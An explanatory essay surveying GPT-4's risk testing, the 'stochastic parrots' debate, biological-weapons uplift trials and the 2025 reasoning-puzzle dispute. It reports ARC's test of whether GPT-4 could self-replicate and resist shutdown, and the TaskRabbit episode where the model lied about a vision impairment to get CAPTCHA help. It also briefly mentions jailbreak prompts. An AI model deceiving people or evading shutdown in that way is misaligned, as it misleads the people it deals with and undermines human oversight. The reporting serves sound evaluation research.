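In March 2023 a programmer, Horace He, gave GPT-4 easy problems from a coding competition site. It solved all ten that dated from before its training data ended and none of ten recent ones. This suggests that the interview scores partly measured recall. The result casts less doubt on the test with the unicorn's missing horn, because the researchers had altered that code themselves. But OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on, so nobody outside the company could search the data for similar drawings.

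Others objected to the vocabulary. Noah Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Washington quoted by Columbia Engineering, thought that people who call a machine intelligent are too quick to apply an idea about humans to it.

Most of these objections concern the evidence and leave open whether the conclusion was right. Hand-picked examples can show that a system sometimes succeeds at a task, but not how often it succeeds or how it fails when the wording changes. To test that, researchers needed new puzzles with secret answers, and the results on those have been disputed ever since.

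### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* covers twelve kinds of risk, including disinformation, weapons, privacy, hacking and job losses. More than 50 outside experts tried to get harmful behaviour out of the model. OpenAI compared an early version, trained to follow instructions but with few safeguards, with the one it released. When asked, the early version suggested ways to kill many people cheaply and places to buy unlicensed guns. The released version refused both requests.

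The testers put the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy, and was likely to help people without scientific training most. Its answers were also often vague or wrong, especially long ones with many steps, and testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. This was an early attempt to measure how much a model helps compared with search engines, but OpenAI did not report how many people took part or how long each needed. Faster research is also only one step toward a weapon, and the testers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model this way.

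One tester linked GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical database and a synthesis-planning tool, and asked it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, which it did. The supplier required a university address for the order, but the compound arrived at the tester's home, and OpenAI could not say whether that was an error. The episode reflects the supplier's checks as much as the model's abilities.

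GPT-4 showed limited hacking ability in testing. It could explain some flaws in a program if the code was short enough, but it was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. It drafted convincing phishing emails when given background on the target. By 2026 language models were finding and exploiting large numbers of software flaws, so this part of the document is badly out of date.

Besides studying misuse by people, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a safety group whose evaluation team later became METR, to find out whether GPT-4 could survive and spread on its own. ARC wrapped the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether the program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, make further copies and protect itself from being shut down, and found that it could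 not.

In the best-known episode from these tests, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The episode can support worries about AI systems themselves, because nobody had dictated the lie, and also worries about misuse, because people had set the task and a fraudster would welcome such an assistant. A single example can't show how often the model would lie, and OpenAI states that the examples in the document are cherry-picked.

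ARC's negative result was weaker evidence than it looked. The group could not fine-tune the model for the task, and it never had the final version, which could take in longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to run new experiments before anyone could judge the released model reliably. OpenAI began selling this version before anyone had run ARC's test on it.

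The firmest numbers concern refusals. OpenAI trained the released model partly with a second copy of GPT-4, which graded each answer against written rules and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones. The released model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. On a standard set of provocative prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for the older model. These figures show that the training changed how the model handled typical requests, but they do not measure how well it would resist a determined user. OpenAI published working examples of "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the safeguards, including one that told the model to play its own opposite.

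### The octopus and the parrot

Some critics thought that GPT-4 understood nothing, and they already had a slogan for this view, "stochastic parrots." It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), which described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. Bender and Koller (2020) had made the argument behind the slogan a year earlier in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding).

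Bender and Koller distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate. Those intentions concern things outside language. A model trained only to predict text is given only form, so they argue that it cannot learn that relation, however much text it is trained on.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict one islander's replies to the other. One day it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to sound right. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can get by with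 "Cool idea, great job!", which has worked before. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never connected these words with actual sticks or bears, so it has no useful reply. GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller typed in a similar plea.

In a companion example, someone trains a model on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no record of what any of them does when run, and then asks it to execute one. The test seems unfair, and the authors say this is the point, because the training data lacks what the model would need.

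The octopus argument contains two claims. The first is that an octopus that has learned only form would eventually be caught out, because people constantly say new things and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. GPT-4's answer about the eggs already counted against this prediction, and current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. The second claim is that a system with no link to the world lacks meaning even if it produces good answers. No test of answers can refute this, so it also gives little help in predicting what a model will be able to do.

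Bender and Koller also accept that a model could learn some meaning from photographs, from questions paired with answers, or from the small tests that programmers store alongside their code. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on people's ratings of its answers as well as on text, so few of the systems people use learn from text alone, as the octopus does.

Stochastic Parrots was mainly about harms that do not depend on the models being clever. Bender and colleagues argue that web text over-represents the views of privileged groups, and that a model trained on it will repeat their prejudices to millions of readers. People read intention into fluent text and so trust it too readily. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. Nobody had misused the software and it had no goals of its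 own, so fears about criminals or runaway machines do not cover the case. The paper also discusses deliberate misuse, such as filling extremist message boards with invented supporters so that recruits feel less alone.

### Evidence of models inside the model

The best reply to the parrot argument comes from looking inside the networks. Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", and researchers can test that claim on a world small enough to describe completely.

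Kenneth Li and colleagues did so in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small GPT-style network on written records of moves in Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. The network received no rules or picture of the board, and there are far too many possible games to memorise, but it learned to predict legal moves. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network used to look for a given fact in the larger network's internal activity, and it could identify which squares held which colour. When they altered that activity to correspond to a different board, the predicted moves changed to match, which showed that the network was using its record of the board to choose moves.

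Yuan and Søgaard (2025) replicated the result in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral. All seven learned the layout of the board, with accuracy of up to 99%, and the features they learned were very similar.

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) addressed Bender and Koller's Java example more directly. It used Karel, a teaching language whose commands move a robot around a grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples had five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The training text never showed the grid partway through a program. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks. A probe could also read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced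 an obstacle after each command, with a combined accuracy of about 82%.

Jin and Rinard tested whether the model had merely stored the list of commands, leaving the probe to work out what they did. They trained new probes to read the same activity as though the commands had different meanings. If the model had stored only the list, the new probes should have done about as well as the original. They did worse, which suggests that the model itself was tracking what the commands did.

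Bender and Koller could reply that their Java example excluded sample inputs and outputs, whereas Jin and Rinard supplied both. The Karel model therefore had the partial link to a world that Bender and Koller admit can teach some meaning. An 8 × 8 grid is also a very small world, and a model of it is weak evidence about learning real objects, such as the coconuts in Bender and Koller's thought experiment. But the before-and-after grids reached the model as ordinary tokens, and the web is full of text that records what people did and what happened as a result. After these experiments it is hard to maintain that predicting text yields only surface patterns. Neither experiment measured how far such internal models extend in a system the size of GPT-4.

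### The letters of 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 31,000 people signed the open letter, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories feared machine-made propaganda and job losses, but also "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. They took GPT-4 to be an early member of a line of such minds. They cited the Sparks paper as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Among the works they cited on the risks of AI with human-competitive intelligence was Stochastic Parrots, which denies that language models understand anything.

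Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but called the rest fearmongering and hype. They saw GPT-4 as a product and blamed its harms on the companies that built and sold it, citing exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Talk of powerful digital minds, they argued, shifts the blame from the builders to the artefact. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. Their complaint differs from OpenAI's worry about misuse because they blamed the manufacturer rather than a hostile customer.

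Their co-author Margaret Mitchell made the more practical point, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that nobody could say what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) did not clarify this, because it refers to models "larger than GPT-4", and a smaller model can be more capable. The organisers did make clear that they were not calling for a halt to all AI research or to products already on sale.

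OpenAI had some reason to take the idea of a pause seriously. Forecasters it consulted before the launch had recommended holding GPT-4 back for another six months, among other measures to make a race between laboratories less likely. OpenAI did not wait that long, and no laboratory paused after the letter. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected them to, because their executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

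On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction, so people could sign it whether they feared a terrorist with an AI-designed virus or a machine that escapes control. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed both dangers in an overview of catastrophic risks the following month. Signing also did not require believing that language models were the kind of AI that might cause extinction, so the signatures are poor evidence of what people thought of GPT-4.

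A scorecard in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which The Decoder summarised, covered the views of 22 prominent figures in AI. Eight thought that large language models could lead to general intelligence, and four thought that general intelligence could lead to doomsday. At least four of the eight were therefore not counted among those who feared catastrophe from general intelligence.

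## Trials of AI help with biological weapons, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's early comparison of GPT-4 with search engines did not show how much better anyone did with the model. Researchers have since run controlled trials, much like those for new drugs, to test whether AI helps people make biological weapons. The results seem to conflict. Language models outscore specialists on written questions about virology, yet in the largest published laboratory trial, novices with AI finished the work no more often than novices without it.

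### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and randomly assign them to use either a language model and the internet or only the internet. Experts then score both groups' work without knowing who had the model. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in scores is probably due to the model.

No trial can ask people to make a weapon, so each uses a substitute, such as a written plan, exam questions or laboratory exercises that need similar skills. Much of the disagreement is about how well these substitutes predict what a real attacker could do.

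### Attack plans on paper

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran one of the earliest trials, using language models from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 teams of three researchers who played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan.

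Four specialists in biology and four in security scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied the biological score by the operational one and took the square root, so a plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3, rather than the ordinary average of 5. Plans written with AI averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, a trial like this would still show a gap at least that large 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

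The make-up of a team mattered much more than whether it had a model. RAND also gave AI to three extra teams with unusual mixes of skills, and they produced both the best plan of the exercise (5.24) and the worst (1.25). The team with the best plan was practised at getting round a model's safeguards, but its chat logs suggested that its score came from careful reading of academic papers. With this much variation and only 12 teams in the main comparison, RAND could easily have missed a real effect. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had overstated its result by announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when it had tested only planning.

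OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, reported a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4. Participants worked alone on five written research tasks, which experts marked out of ten. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists with GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so it is unclear whether their larger gain came from their expertise or the unrestricted model. OpenAI also found that detailed instructions were easier to find online than it had expected.

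### Better than specialists on screen

The case for concern grew stronger in 2025, when Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 279 questions on practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in each expert's own speciality. Newer models have extended the lead. On a similar test about human pathogens, 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, while experts scored 31%, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

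A novice may not know what to ask a model, so the model's own test score doesn't measure uplift, meaning how much it improves what the novice can do. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments a range of difficult questions and computer tasks, some with a limit of 13 hours. On the virology test, novices with only the internet scored 5% and those with AI scored 28%, while experts without AI scored 22%. The scores are low partly because an answer counted as right only if the person picked every correct statement from a list and no others, and because the experts had at most half an hour per question.

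Across all the tasks, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%. This is a very large effect, with accuracy about three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, appears to be a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) rather than of accuracies.

On many tasks a model working alone did better than a novice using one, so novices were not getting all the help the models could give. AI did not help on one task, for which the researchers had given everyone the published paper it was based on. The internet-only group scored 58% on it, compared with 53% for the group with AI. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is shaky, but it fits the idea that much of a model's help to a novice is providing the right document at the right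 moment. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the companies' safeguards.

### Anthropic's precaution and Amazon's threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than before, partly because of an uplift trial in which novices wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon and experts graded the plans. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Opus 4 had performed significantly better than Google search and earlier models. Zhang and colleagues point out that trials of this kind had tiny samples, sometimes only eight to ten people.

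The safeguards described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) make Opus 4 harder to use for catastrophic harm and protect its parameters from theft. Anthropic called the decision to use them precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons. It did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous.

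*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights had 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science write attack plans, 139 of them for biological weapons. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Some worked with an unreleased Amazon model from the start, some worked without it, and some wrote a plan without it and revised the plan with it the next day. The researchers put the burden of proof on showing uplift, which they counted as "material" only if the model improved the same score both for people starting from scratch and for people revising. Each improvement also had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale.

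No score for the biological plans met that standard, although experts judged the instruction in 19% of the AI-assisted plans to be expert quality. Plans for radiological weapons did meet the standard. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and the model fell below the threshold in a repeat test.

The two companies therefore respond differently to a small or noisy trial. If the margin of error is wide, Anthropic adds safeguards because it cannot rule out uplift, while Amazon records no uplift because it cannot confirm any. Neither rule is unreasonable, but Anthropic's will sometimes burden legitimate biologists for no benefit. That seems a less serious mistake than missing a real danger, as Amazon's rule sometimes will, when the harm could be an epidemic.

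### The laboratory trial

All these trials took place at a desk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research group Active Site ran in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. The group recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. For eight weeks, the participants spent four hours a day in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these tasks formed the core of the trial.

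Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. The AI group could use the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with their safety filters switched off, while software blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. Participants were trained only in safety. They were given only the goal of each task and had to work out how to reach it and which supplies to request. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

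Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, as did five in the internet-only group.

### What four successes against five can show

Four of 77 people succeeded with AI (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, which taken literally means that AI made people about a fifth less likely to succeed. But so few people succeeded that one more success with AI and one fewer without it would have raised the ratio to 1.23, and AI would have appeared to help.

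Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio, which is roughly the range of true ratios that would fit the data reasonably well. If the real success rate without AI is 6.6%, the interval corresponds to a rate with AI of between 1.6% and 17%. The trial is therefore compatible with AI greatly reducing novices' chance of success and with AI making them more than two and a half times as likely to succeed.

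Statistical significance was also hard to reach. Five people in the internet-only group succeeded, so 13 in the AI group, or 17%, would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

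The trial's plan was reasonable given that the researchers expected 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group to finish. About 75 people in each group would have been plenty to detect that difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters separately predicted 12% and 27%. Everyone underestimated how hard the work was, and a trial with only nine successes provides little information, however many people take part.

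Still, the result rules out a fivefold increase in the success rate from AI. With an increase that large, about 25 people in that group should have finished.

The partial results slightly favour AI. On one of the more basic tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. This analysis deserves less trust than one planned in advance, but a modest benefit from the models of mid-2025 seems more likely than none.

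### Why tests and laboratory work disagree

A test question already describes the problem in the right terms and includes the relevant facts. A beginner at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter, describe them, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why models that do well on experts' questions may help novices much less. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and people who used the models more did no better on the one task the researchers could analyse this way.

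Some of the knowledge may also be hard to convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while people without AI grew more confident that it would have helped them.

People who doubt that chatbots will produce bioterrorists take this as confirmation. They argue that laboratory work depends on "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. On this view, even a model trained on every paper in virology would be little help to someone with no laboratory experience. That would also explain why models became useful sooner for hacking, which needs no laboratory.

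SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helps to design many of these tests, disagrees with the tacit-knowledge view. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), its study with RAND, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. The original analysis had seemed to support the tacit-knowledge view. In one task, 56 members of the AI group requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, so the rest had apparently failed at the bench.

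But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% for all 56. Much of the failure came from a planning step that someone could do entirely at a computer, and the models had often given wrong advice about it. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tried no longer made these mistakes.

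The reanalysis weakens the claim that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. It does not show that a newer model would have helped many more participants finish, because those who planned correctly may also have been more careful workers, and more than half of them still failed. A trial with 2026 models would plausibly find greater uplift, but only running one can test that prediction.

SecureBio's scientists also argue that people exaggerate the barrier of tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes routine skills, which a beginner can learn in weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 biology degrees in 2022. The laboratory trial somewhat supports their argument, since more than half of the internet-only group mastered a task that the researchers had expected to be hard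 for beginners.

But RAND counted only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and if routine skills are so common, a lack of them cannot explain why there were so few. Attackers may have lacked expert judgement, which would make a model that supplies it dangerous. Or perhaps almost nobody with the skills wants to kill people this way, in which case better models add less to the risk.

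Manual skill and judgement do not explain the whole gap, because desk-based trials also disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues found large gains on individual questions, while RAND and Amazon found none they could confirm in complete biological plans. One bad step can make a plan fail, so getting more steps right may not make it workable. Anthropic's trial, which was small, did find a gain in complete plans.

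It may be more useful to study people with some scientific training than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university biology could gain more than beginners, because they ask better questions and can recognise a bad answer. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. The research may have been innocent, and the number of cases doesn't show how much the models helped. But these users were trained scientists, unlike the people in most of the trials.

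### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the best-known version of the marginal-risk objection in a paper on open-weight models. They argued that showing a model can produce dangerous information is not enough. An analyst must also identify the threat, the risk that existed without such models, the existing defences, the risk the model adds and how easily society could defend against that added risk, and state any assumptions. They concluded that research at the time was too thin to establish the marginal risk of open models.

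Under this framework, arguments from test scores are incomplete, because a model's 61% on questions about pathogens does not show how much a textbook and a search engine would have achieved, or whether a supplier would have refused the order. The trials are a clear improvement because they include a comparison group, but they still cover only part of the framework. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody in any of the trials had to get past a real supplier or the police.

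The usual objection to waiting for careful trials is that they take too long. RAND's report appeared about six months after the period the models it tested came from. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the eight-week laboratory trial, and the models used in the trial were no longer the best by the time the paper came out in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. If a company releases a model and waits for a definitive trial, people will have replaced the model by the time the results arrive, and the company cannot take it back if it was open-weight.

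This is a strong argument against being reassured by an old null result, and it supports some caution before release. It does not show that the newer models are dangerous, because better test scores have already been poor predictors of what beginners do in the lab. The sensible response is probably to repeat the hands-on trials more often and to choose tasks that more people can finish.

Another problem is that the internet now includes AI tools. Zhang and colleagues had to keep the AI summaries in Google's results away from their control group, and Hong and colleagues blocked AI websites. Such comparisons measure what language models as a whole have added since people had only search engines, rather than what one more release adds when capable models are already free to download.

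### Uplift as evidence of scientific ability

These trials are about misuse, but they also bear on whether language models are a route to general intelligence. To guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work, a model would have to diagnose failures from vague descriptions and poor photographs, keep track of a long plan and notice its own mistakes. A biologist developing a vaccine needs an assistant with the same abilities. If models greatly improved beginners' laboratory work, that would alarm people who fear terrorists and also be evidence that the models have broad scientific ability.

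How much these trials show about a model's general intelligence depends on the kind of help it gives. In its 2024 report, OpenAI distinguished better access to known information from help in creating something new, and concentrated on access. A model could help a novice a great deal just by finding, sorting and explaining what others have published, which is consistent with the view that language models only recombine their training text. It would be harder to reconcile that view with a model inventing a method that no expert knew. OpenAI also scored its participants on innovation, and the scores were low with or without GPT-4.

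Weak uplift, however, is poor evidence that a model lacks ability, because the person using it may be the limiting factor. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone outscored the novices who used them. Models can now do some tasks without a novice. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading agents match or beat human experts. In one experiment, a model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which completed the task. The researchers concluded that such agents could speed up medical research and that they lower the expertise needed for misuse.

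In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which an agent must interpret raw experimental results. The company wants to help biologists make sense of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Such assistance could also have helped the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial, who had nobody to ask.

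## The reasoning puzzles of 2025 and the case against language models

In the biology trials, people worked with the models, so a failure could have been the person's. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a June 2025 paper by six Apple researchers, tested language models on puzzles without human help. It reported that accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were hard enough. Gary Marcus asked in a headline whether this was "a knockout blow for LLMs". François Chollet and Yann LeCun had been making their own cases against language models for years. Many of the critics' claims were specific enough to test, and other researchers had tested many of these by the end of 2026.

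### Apple's four puzzles

The Apple team studied reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of steps before answering. The team distrusted the usual mathematics tests. Models did worse on a 2025 American school competition than on the 2024 edition, although people found the 2025 questions easier, so the older questions may have leaked into the training data. With a puzzle, researchers can add pieces to raise the difficulty without changing the rules, and they can check every move with a simulator.

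In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. Before the largest of n disks can move, the other n − 1 must move to the spare peg, and afterwards they must move again to sit on top of the largest. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2^n − 1. Three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

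In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers must swap sides along a line with one gap, which takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver restacks blocks into a given arrangement.

The team ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long reasoning, and measured only accuracy for OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, the models without long reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used less text. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero, which happened at around eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi.

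Near the point of failure, the reasoning models also wrote less, though most were well below their output limit. They failed at about the same puzzle size even when given the solution procedure. This surprised Shojaee and colleagues, since following a procedure should be easier than devising one. Solution length did not predict failure across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11, perhaps because the web has few worked examples of the larger crossings.

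### Output limits, impossible crossings and a short program

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that appeared within days, blames the design of the experiment. Its human author says Claude Opus wrote most of it.

One complaint is that the answers were too long to write down. At about ten tokens a move, a solution takes some 41,000 tokens for twelve disks and 82,000 for thirteen, so only towers of thirteen or more disks exceed the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed. Eight disks take about 2,600. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well short of the limit and suggests that they cut their answers short, as one did when it wrote that it would not continue the pattern because the answer was getting too long. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, which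 stopping early does not explain. The complaint is therefore valid only for the very tall towers, which the Apple team dropped.

Lawsen was right that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, and Apple had marked models down for not finding one. Apple's team removed those cases and replied that models were already failing at three pairs. That reply looks weaker after Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on only solvable crossings. The model had little trouble with three pairs and could get 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It struggled with four and especially five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of the puzzle's difficulty.

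The same team gave Gemini the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer could not explain a failure. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without progress.

Finally, Lawsen argued that models can solve much larger towers if they are allowed to write a program. When asked for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, several models supplied one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a success rate. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are all over the web, and compared the request to that of a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration.

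That is a fair answer if the question is how well a model reasons unaided, but it matters much less for either of the dangers people worry about. Outside the test, an agent can usually run the code it writes, and so can a criminal using one. Apple's result still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long mechanical procedure in writing, even when they were given it, which is a narrower finding than the headlines suggested.

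### LeCun's argument that errors multiply

LeCun had predicted this sort of failure in 2023. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, with no way back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the error rate is 1% per token, the chance that a 100-token answer contains no errors is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens it is 0.004%. LeCun concluded that systems which write one token after another are bound to fail on long answers, and that more training cannot fix this.

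The Tower of Hanoi suits this argument unusually well because every move must be legal and the model can't take any back. Applying the formula to moves instead of tokens, with a 1% error rate, gives the following.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The error rate is the same in every row, yet a graph of success against the number of disks would look like a collapse, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by giving models the procedure for a ten-disk tower, with the labels scrambled so that the models could not recite a solution from memory. Accuracy fell with the number of moves as it would if small random errors were accumulating, which is evidence against a sudden failure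 of reasoning. A constant error rate does not explain some of Apple's results. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

As a general limit on language models, the formula depends on two assumptions: that every token carries the same independent risk, and that a mistake can never be repaired. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attacks the assumption of equal risk. On its account most tokens are nearly safe and a few key ones carry the sense of the whole, so that

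P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where k is the number of key tokens. If 10 tokens in 100 have an error rate of 1% and the rest have 0.01%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 37% to about 90%. This only postpones the trouble, however. If the key tokens keep pace with the length of the answer, the chance still shrinks exponentially, just more slowly.

The better reply is that models can correct mistakes. Reasoning models often revise earlier steps, and engineers can build checks into the harness. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used such checks on a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which needs 1,048,575 moves. The researchers made each move a separate task, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and had the model vote on each move until one candidate led by a set number of votes. The system finished without an error.

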